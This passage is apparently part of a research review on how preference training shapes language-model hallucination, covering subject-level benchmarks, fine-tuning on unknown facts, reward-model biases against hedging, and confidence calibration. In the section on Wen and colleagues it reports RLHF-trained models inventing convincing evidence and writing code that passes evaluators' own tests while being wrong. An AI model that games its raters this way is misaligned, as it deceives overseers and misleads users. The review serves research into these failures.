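The choice of test questions also affects the comparison between subjects. In biomedicine, Alpaca's hallucination rate was 54% on the full question set but 76% on the test sample, so the sample was much harder than the full set. In open domain, the rate was about 65% on both, so the sample was no harder.

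### Fewer false claims or shorter answers

Li, Chen and colleagues report that the models wrote more concise answers after training, which alone can lower the share of responses with a false claim. They also calculated the share of claims in each response that were false and averaged it over all responses in a subject.

| Subject | Alpaca before | Alpaca after | Vicuna before | Vicuna after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
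| Biomedicine | 30.92% | 28.32% | 27.75% | 25.90% |
| Finance | 29.01% | 28.65% | 25.28% | 23.87% |
| Science | 13.15% | 13.83% | 13.79% | 13.45% |
| Education | 28.86% | 26.33% | 27.62% | 25.39% |
| Open domain | 29.03% | 25.02% | 30.31% | 25.78% |

By this measure the changes are smaller, and Alpaca got slightly worse in science. Open domain still improved most in both models.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from shorter answers. Suppose that each response contains k claims and that each claim has the same independent chance q of being false. The share of responses with at least one false claim is then

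1 − (1 − q)^k

For Alpaca in education, the figures before training imply about 4.6 claims per response. If that number had stayed the same while the share of claims that were false (q) fell from 28.9% to 26.3%, the share of responses with a false claim would have dropped by about 4 points. It dropped by 15 points, so most of the improvement may have come from shorter answers.

By the same calculation, a lower error rate per claim accounts for about 6 of Alpaca's 10 points and 7 of Vicuna's 11 in open domain. These are only estimates, because real answers vary in length and their errors tend to cluster. They suggest that the open-domain result is better evidence of improved accuracy than the education result, even though Alpaca's drop in education looks larger.

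Another source of doubt is that GPT-4 both corrected the preferred answers and graded the test. If it mistakes a false statement for a true one, it will leave the statement in the preferred answer and later mark it as true in the test. A model trained on GPT-4's corrections could therefore look more accurate than it is.

Li, Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of human annotators, who agreed with it between 91.5% and 94.7% of the time, depending on the subject. But the annotators checked ChatGPT's responses, not Alpaca's or Vicuna's. High agreement was easier to reach because most of ChatGPT's claims were true. In science, GPT-4 marked only about 6% of ChatGPT's claims as false, so a judge that marked every claim as true might also have agreed with the annotators more than 90% of the time.

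### GPT-4's results by category

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows accuracy by category on nine internal factuality tests designed to provoke errors. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model, with significant gains in every category. OpenAI's announcement gives the improvement as 40%, which implies that accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 67%.

The chart compares GPT-4 with three earlier versions of ChatGPT, all based on GPT-3.5. It has no results for GPT-4 before RLHF. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are different pretrained models, so the gain in each category combines the effects of better pretraining and any changes to later training stages.

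An appendix to the same report compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and exam sections. The average score barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, but scores on some of them changed a lot. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| US National Chemistry Olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
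| AP Physics 2 | 62.2% | 71.1% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Many of these exams are short. The AP Chemistry and AP Microeconomics scores are consistent with 60 questions per exam, which would mean that each score changed by eight answers. Among 28 exams, chance would probably produce a few changes this large. Both chemistry exams improved and both economics exams got worse, which might be worth testing with more questions, but patterns like this are easy to find in a long list of results.

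Multiple-choice scores are also only indirect evidence about fabrication. OpenAI also says in its announcement that RLHF makes exam results worse unless developers work to prevent it. The stable average may therefore depend on that work, and other developers' models could show a different pattern.

### Subject scores for finished models

More recent benchmarks cover subjects that HaluEval 2.0 does not test separately, such as law and software engineering, but they test finished models. In the 2025 results for AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Jackson and colleagues found that no model was best at everything:

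| Subject | Model with the highest net score, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

Weaker models also did well in some subjects. Grok 4 Fast, for instance, ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing a model by its results in the relevant subject when factual knowledge matters.

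Artificial Analysis presents the current version's subject scores as a color chart, with a separate scale for each subject that runs from green for the best score to red for the worst. This makes it easy to see which model does best on legal questions, but not whether models in general fabricate more about law than about health. A model could be green in law and yellow in health and still give more wrong answers about law.

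The effect of preference-based training on a subject is the change in the model's error rate, so even exact scores for the finished model are not enough to measure it. Suppose a finished model gets 30% of law questions and 20% of health questions wrong. If its error rates before the training were 40% in law and 20% in health, the training helped in law and made no difference in health. If they were 20% and 30%, it made the model worse in law and better in health.

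Differences between subjects can also arise before preference-based training. Li, Chen and colleagues tested several pretrained models, including Galactica, trained mostly on scientific text, and Falcon, trained on general web pages. Galactica made at least one false claim in 59% of its finance responses, compared with 40% for Falcon. In the open domain, Galactica did better, with a rate of 52% compared with Falcon's 62%. The models also differ in size and in how their developers cleaned the data, so the type of text may not be the only cause.

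Supervised fine-tuning can have uneven effects too. In another experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, an early Meta model, on two sets of instructions. One was general, and the other left out instructions that were very easy or very hard for the model. With the second set, the share of responses with a false claim was 21 percentage points lower in the open domain but only 4 points lower in finance.

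Hallucination rates also depend on how the model chooses each token. Llama 2-Chat can take the most probable token every time, or pick at random from the few most probable. Switching to random picks raised its hallucination rate by 11 points in biomedicine and lowered it by 10 points in education. These shifts are about as large as the open-domain improvements from preference training, even though the model did not change.

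### Topics in real conversations

Benchmark questions may also differ from what people actually ask. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, checked 400 real English conversations with chatbots, each with two questions and two responses. They grouped the conversations by the topic of the first question, using an automatic method, and left out story writing and coding because those responses are hard to judge objectively. Human annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 responses. Some of the rates by topic were:

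| Topic | Share of responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Science, physics and environment | 33% |
| Languages and translation | 33% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
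| Philosophy, definitions and legal concepts | 0% |

The 24 topics averaged only about 33 responses each, so two topics need to differ by about 23 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap between mathematics and business emails is large enough, but the gap between medicine and finance is not.

The zero rate in the last row is weak evidence about legal questions, because much of that group probably had little to do with law. Its most typical words include "meaning", "life", "universe" and "twins" as well as "legal" and "offense".

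Ren and colleagues also used a broader definition of hallucination than Li, Chen and colleagues. About a third of the hallucinations they found were responses that conflicted with the user's request. In one example, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. The annotators counted this as a hallucination because it did not answer the question, whether or not the description was accurate. Responses that contradicted known facts made up 20% of all responses.

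These conversations also provide little evidence about preference-based training, because more than half were with models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They date from April to August 2023 and involve 25 models, but 46% were with Vicuna-13B, a larger version of the Vicuna model that Li, Chen and colleagues used as a baseline. Another 7.5% were with a larger version of Alpaca.

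According to OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses to real ChatGPT requests contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5's newer thinking model. The chart combines all topics, so it does not show where the improvement was largest. Both models could search the web, which makes their answers less dependent on what they learned in training.

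## What the model knows and what raters can check

The effect of preference-based training could vary by subject because models know more about some subjects than others, or because raters find mistakes more easily in some subjects. The main experiments on these two causes do not compare subjects directly, but they show how each could produce a difference.

### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

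John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to fabricate even if every training example is true. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, he reasoned that a pretrained model already holds many facts and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what to do with them. One training example might ask for the genre of Star Wars and give the answer "sci-fi". If the model picked up that fact in pretraining, it learns to answer from facts it already has. Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the answer "Solo". If the pretraining data did not mention the film, the model learns to produce a name without any basis for it. The people who write the examples cannot easily avoid this, because they do not know which facts the model has.

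Yoav Goldberg (2023) set out the argument more fully in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and explained why reinforcement learning might do better. A made-up answer is usually wrong and scores badly, so over many questions the model should learn to answer from knowledge or abstain. The scorer needs to know whether the answer is right, but not what the model knows.

This works only if the scorer recognises wrong answers. Schulman doubted that RLHF met this condition, because raters may lack the information to check a claim, and he said RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Raters' comparisons also show which answer they prefer but not by how much. Goldberg added that a model that never says "I don't know" cannot earn a reward for saying it. He suggested teaching the phrase with supervised examples first, but warned that a model might then overuse it.

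A reader replied to Goldberg that the supervised version of InstructGPT had hallucinated less than the RLHF version. But that result came from tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, so the model can imitate a good answer without stating anything it has no basis for. Goldberg had limited his argument to questions that a model answers from memory. InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA with RLHF fits his argument better, although many of those questions are about popular myths rather than obscure facts.

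### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the part of the argument about supervised fine-tuning. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions about people, places and organisations. To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question in ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They called a fact "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was correct, as happened with 36% of the questions. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was correct for all ten prompts.

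Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes, when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all, and the more unknown facts the dataset contained, the worse the model did on new questions.

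A simple equation fits their results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

Here K is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. Accuracy is the percentage of test questions answered correctly. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, learning all the known ones raises accuracy from 36.9% to about 40.6%. Learning all the unknown ones as well lowers it to about 36.4%.

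The damage also spread to other kinds of question. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming company founders. When the model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on even highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented most of this. The table gives results, as shares of all test questions, for a training set in which half the questions were known and half were unknown.

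| Labels for unknown facts | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Stopped early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With the new labels, the model gave less than half as many wrong answers, but its share of correct answers fell by four to seven percentage points.

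The study covers only one model, short answers and supervised fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that DPO could have a similar effect, since its preferred answers can also contain facts the model lacks, but they did not test this.

### Guessing or forgetting

Schulman's explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) points to a different cause. The study, which shares an author with the PaLM experiment, repeated that experiment with open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The main test model's accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. It did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

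To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million invented facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million with codes lowered it by no more than four. The two kinds should have done similar harm if the model were only learning to answer without knowledge.

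Other invented names were partly realistic and partly code. The table shows the effect of 10,000 invented facts of each kind. Similarity is the average cosine similarity, before training, between the model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities. A value of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy (points) |
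|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| All code | 0.45 | 2.1 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model's memory as a store that links a representation of each name, k, to an answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old name by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

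The angle brackets stand for inner products, which are larger when two vectors point in similar directions. η is the size of the training step, u_y and u_a are the output directions for answer y and for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average output direction of the answers the model currently predicts. The last factor is the overlap between the representations of the two names. Bergadena and Milan have similar representations, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. A code has little overlap with Milan, so teaching the model a fact about a code pushes its answer for Milan only slightly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related result, in which models that had learned new facts became more likely to produce the new answers in irrelevant contexts.

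If the same thing happens with other kinds of names, it could affect subjects unevenly. For instance, fine-tuning on many new drugs would damage a model's knowledge of drugs with similar names more than its knowledge of court cases.

This evidence suggests that guessing does not fully explain the damage to known facts. It is less relevant to Schulman's main concern, how a model responds when it never had the fact. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had reliably recalled before, so they measured forgetting. A model could forget some facts through interference and also learn to guess about others.

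Their remedy resembles part of RLHF. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalised the model during further training if its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy fell by two points instead of about 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. RLHF's drift penalty also keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, which might protect facts it has already learned. Kaplan and colleagues note the connection but did not test RLHF.

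### How a model responds to unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 7B to study the case Schulman had described. They propose that a model answers questions beyond its knowledge with a "blind guess", a default response that works best on average across the unfamiliar examples in its training data.

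In one experiment, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, the model tended to choose the right letter when the question was familiar, and moved towards choosing B half the time and C half the time as questions became less familiar. With open questions, labelling unfamiliar examples "I don't know" taught the model to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When they used the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

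They found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the reward determines the default. Both versions of their reward gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options then earns

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

on average. When abstaining also cost 3 points, guessing was the better choice and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, the model learned to abstain. This supports Goldberg's claim that reinforcement learning can respond to what a model knows, but the rewards came from an answer key. With preference-based training, a reward model has to take the key's place.

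Reward models make the same kind of error. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, whether they were true or false. When all the unfamiliar training examples were false, the models gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

This matters for longer answers, where checking every response during training is expensive. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to score biographies and film or book plots. Both started from Llama 2 7B and learned from automatic fact checks. The "standard" one was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which included true statements that Llama 2 7B could not have verified, so it learned that unfamiliar claims could score highly. The "conservative" one was trained on texts by Llama 2 7B itself. Most of what Llama 2 7B writes about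 unfamiliar topics is false, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The figures are the average share of a response's claims that were true. The language model made about as many true claims when trained with the conservative reward model as with the standard one, and far fewer false ones, so the result did not come from leaving out correct information. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the model trained with the conservative reward correctly mentioned puppets.

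Kang and colleagues used factual scores, not preferences, but their result suggests a problem for RLHF as well. Even if raters check every claim and prefer the true ones, a reward model that lacks the facts may learn only that raters prefer specific, unfamiliar claims. It will then reward false claims of the same kind. This would be most likely in subjects where the reward model has the least factual knowledge.

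### When a familiar name prevents an "I don't know"

A model also has to recognise when it lacks an answer. In a 2025 study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread research site, researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this by looking for "features", patterns of internal activity that they could link to a particular concept.

The researchers asked the model which sport is played by Michael Batkin, whose name it did not recognise. As a plain text predictor, the model completed the sentence with "pickleball". In its usual chat format, it responded that it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in chats. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed this default, and the model answered "basketball". They then artificially activated the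 known-answer features for Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but has not learned the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

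A subject with familiar names but obscure details could therefore produce more fabrication than one where the names are obscure too. But the evidence comes from a few examples, and the researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get clear effects. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The study does not identify which stage of training built the mechanism, so it cannot show whether preference-based training strengthens or weakens it.

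Models sometimes give false answers even when they have the relevant knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two scientists matched a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations. In many cases, the models answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. For example, if the description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, a model may still choose Einstein over Fermi because Einstein is so strongly associated with the theory. Teaching a model to abstain on unfamiliar subjects would not prevent this kind of error.

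### Errors that raters miss

A model may have enough knowledge of a subject to benefit from feedback and still get poor feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators, native English speakers experienced in this kind of reading, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests.

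Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models. One learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and the other from human judgements of the reading task itself. They had too few human judgements for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. This is not strictly preference-based training, but the evaluators also relied on simple tests, and they agreed with this reward almost as well as they agreed with one another.

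In all three cases evaluators approved more answers after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely changed.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task judgements | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
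| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The error rates are shares of all judgements. The approval rates are shares of wrong answers, counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The evaluators had not become careless. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

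The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence than the model before training, which also fabricated evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, so the error was easier to spot. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that often passed every test the evaluators tried. One such program passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, while an earlier version passed 58% but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

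The reading result shows that a source text helps raters only if they have time to use it. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only about three. A rater judging a summary of a long contract could face the same problem.

Confident wording can also hide errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated answers of varying assertiveness and found that assertiveness distorted people's judgements of errors. People also preferred more assertive answers, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, which would make their mistakes harder to catch.

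Neither study settles whether experts catch more errors, though it is reasonable to expect that they do and that results are therefore better in subjects where developers hire them. Wen and colleagues chose evaluators with relevant experience but did not compare more and less skilled ones, which they say deserves study. Their models were also small by current standards. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find.

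### How knowledge and checking combine

A hypothetical example shows how these two causes could interact. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a rater detects a wrong answer with probability d. The rater gives 1 point to any answer that seems right and subtracts 1 point for a detected error.

| Outcome | Probability if the model answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
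| Right | p | 1 |
| Wrong, but the rater misses it | (1 − p)(1 − d) | 1 |
| Wrong, and the rater detects it | (1 − p)d | −1 |

Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives the average score for answering:

1 − 2d(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so training favours answering whenever the average score for an answer is positive. At a given level of accuracy, that average depends on how many errors raters detect. If the model would be right 30% of the time in each of two subjects and raters detect half of all errors in the first, answering scores 0.3 on average and the model learns to guess. If they detect 90% in the second, answering scores −0.26 on average and the model learns to abstain. The break-even detection rate at 30% accuracy is about 71%.

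Whether training favours answering also depends on how much the model knows. If the model were right 60% of the time in the second subject, answering would score 0.28, and training would favour it even with the stricter raters. But when raters miss at least half of all errors, abstaining never scores higher than answering, however little the model knows. With d below 0.5, answering gets a positive score even if the model is always wrong.

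In Wen and colleagues' study, programming evaluators approved 29.6% of wrong programs before the model was trained, which means they detected about 70%. After training, they detected 52%. For a model that is right 30% of the time, that drop would raise the average score for answering from 0.01 to 0.27. The illustration treats the detection rate as fixed, but training can lower it, making guessing more rewarding as training continues.

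The illustration also assumes that the language model can tell the two subjects apart. If it cannot, and questions from both are equally common, guessing scores 0.02 on average and the model will learn to guess in both. The model must also have some sense of whether it knows an answer, and it must sometimes abstain during training to learn that abstaining can score higher than guessing.

In RLHF, if the reward model overrates unfamiliar claims, as the standard one in Kang and colleagues' study did, the effective detection rate is lower than the raters' own. Raters also compare pairs of answers instead of giving fixed points, and they sometimes reject a correct answer. They may dislike abstentions and hedged answers, which would reward guessing even when they catch most errors. The score for an undetected error measures only what the training rewards, not the harm the error can do, for example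 to a patient who acts on false medical advice.

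## How raters and reward models score hedged answers

A model that is unsure of an answer can hedge it ("I think it's Nouakchott"), give a confidence score ("Confidence: 4 out of 10") or abstain. Its token probabilities also reflect its confidence, but most users never see them. A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and misleading by another. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every reply as "The answer is X", users who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time.

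Raters usually see only the wording of an answer, so their choices can teach a model to hedge more or less often, regardless of its token probabilities. A false answer with a hedge doesn't count as fabrication because it isn't presented as fact. A model that learns to drop its hedges will therefore fabricate more, even if it is wrong no more often than before.

Most of the measurements concern hedges and confidence figures. DeVilling argues that raters also penalise "I don't know", but the essay is philosophical and has no measurements of its own.

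### Hedges in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against hedges in raters' choices, a reward model and finished chat models. They studied raters' choices in four public datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had used to train a reward model. Two came from OpenAI, one with answers based on web research and one with summaries. The third was Anthropic's HH dataset, and the fourth was synthetic, so some of its preferences may not come from people. The table shows how often hedges and confident phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared.

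| Wording | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Confident phrase | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedged and confident wording were both significantly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than confident ones.

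The bias was small. Of all the texts with a hedge, raters preferred about 47% and rejected 53%.

The reward model showed a much larger gap between plain and hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with replies based on 30 common openings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident openings 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86. Under the logistic formula used to fit reward models, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies an estimated 99.7% chance that a rater would prefer the plain one. A 53–47 split corresponds to a gap of about 0.1 points.

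The difference may arise because hedges often appear in longer, more careful texts, which raters like for other reasons. The raw percentages would then understate raters' dislike of the hedge itself. Another possible reason is that the test replies were unlike the training data. Zhou and colleagues describe them as only openings, such as "I think it's", so the scores do not show how the reward model would weigh a hedge against a correct answer. The test also covered only one reward model and one kind of question.

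To look for the bias in trained models, Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions, using prompts that asked for some expression of confidence. The pretrained and supervised versions used more hedges than confident phrases, while the RLHF version used more confident phrases than hedges. So did six of the nine chat models they tested from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

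This is what we would expect from the reward scores. Plain statements score best, but when a prompt asks for an expression of confidence, a confident phrase scores 2.7 points higher than a hedge. The link is only indirect, though, because OpenAI did not train its models with OpenAssistant's reward model.

### Newer reward models and differences between subjects

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the top model in a standard reward model ranking. This time the test used complete answers, each worded once as "The answer is X" and once as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

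The study measured how often reward models scored a correct answer above a wrong one, and how much that share fell when the correct answer was hedged. It also compared each wrong answer with a hedged version. A good reward model should score the hedged version higher, since hedging makes a wrong answer less harmful. The last four columns show how often the hedged version scored higher on each of four question sets.

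| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 27% | 38% | 31% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3% | 6% | 24% | 17% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

The newer models lost more than twice as much accuracy as the old one, partly because the old model ranked answers at roughly chance level to begin with and so had less accuracy to lose. But most of the newer models also penalised hedges on wrong answers more consistently. The top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly worded wrong one only 46% of the time, averaged over the four sets.

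These columns also come closest, among these studies, to measuring the penalty by subject. The four newer models gave the hedged wrong answer a higher score about 3% of the time on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and 25% of the time on PlausibleQA's general factual questions. The penalty therefore looks stronger in mathematics, but one model accounts for much of the difference, and the two datasets differ in more than subject. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but Fein and colleagues report a single figure for all of them, so their results cannot show whether reward models penalise hedges more in one profession than in another.

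Hedge counts in preference data would also be hard to compare across subjects. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), programs that detect hedges depend heavily on the field they were built for. In a contract, for example, "may" often grants permission rather than expressing doubt. A simple word count could therefore find a difference between law and medicine that has nothing to do with raters.

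Fein and colleagues also found a way to remove most of the penalty without retraining the reward model. They averaged its internal activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. For each new answer with activation h, they then calculated the score from

h′ = h − (p · h) p

which is the same activation with its component along p taken out. The fall in accuracy shrank to less than 2 points in every model, and the old model became slightly more accurate with hedges than without. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

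After the correction, the reward models usually scored direct answers higher on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they ranked incorrectly. This is promising because it suggests that a reward model can favour hedges where its own rankings are uncertain. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so they could not show whether it would learn to hedge in the right places.

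### Rewards for high confidence figures

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with confidence figures in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from a reward-model benchmark and added a random confidence figure to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this figure, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher figure above the other, whether raters had preferred or rejected the answer.

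Chat models showed the same tendency. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, supervised models gave a wide range of ratings. After training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or DPO, they gave mostly high ratings.

Leng and colleagues designed two modified versions of PPO to correct this. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. It trains the reward model further on answers with random confidence figures, using the loss

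−log σ( r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low) ) − log σ( r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high) )

The first term of the loss is small when the reward model scores a preferred answer higher with a high confidence figure than with a low one. The second is small when it scores a rejected answer higher with a low confidence figure than with a high one. The reward model therefore learns to favour high confidence in good answers and low confidence in poor ones.

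The second version, PPO-C, keeps the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence figure from the answer, scores the rest, and calculates

adjusted reward = r + 2 (r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the stated confidence, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 when the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 when it states 0.1. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.1.

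Both methods treat a good score as evidence that an answer is right, without checking whether it is. They would therefore give a bonus for high confidence to the kind of convincing error that raters miss.

Leng and colleagues tested the methods by measuring expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. The table gives this error, in percentage points, for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first.

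| Test set | Supervised | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

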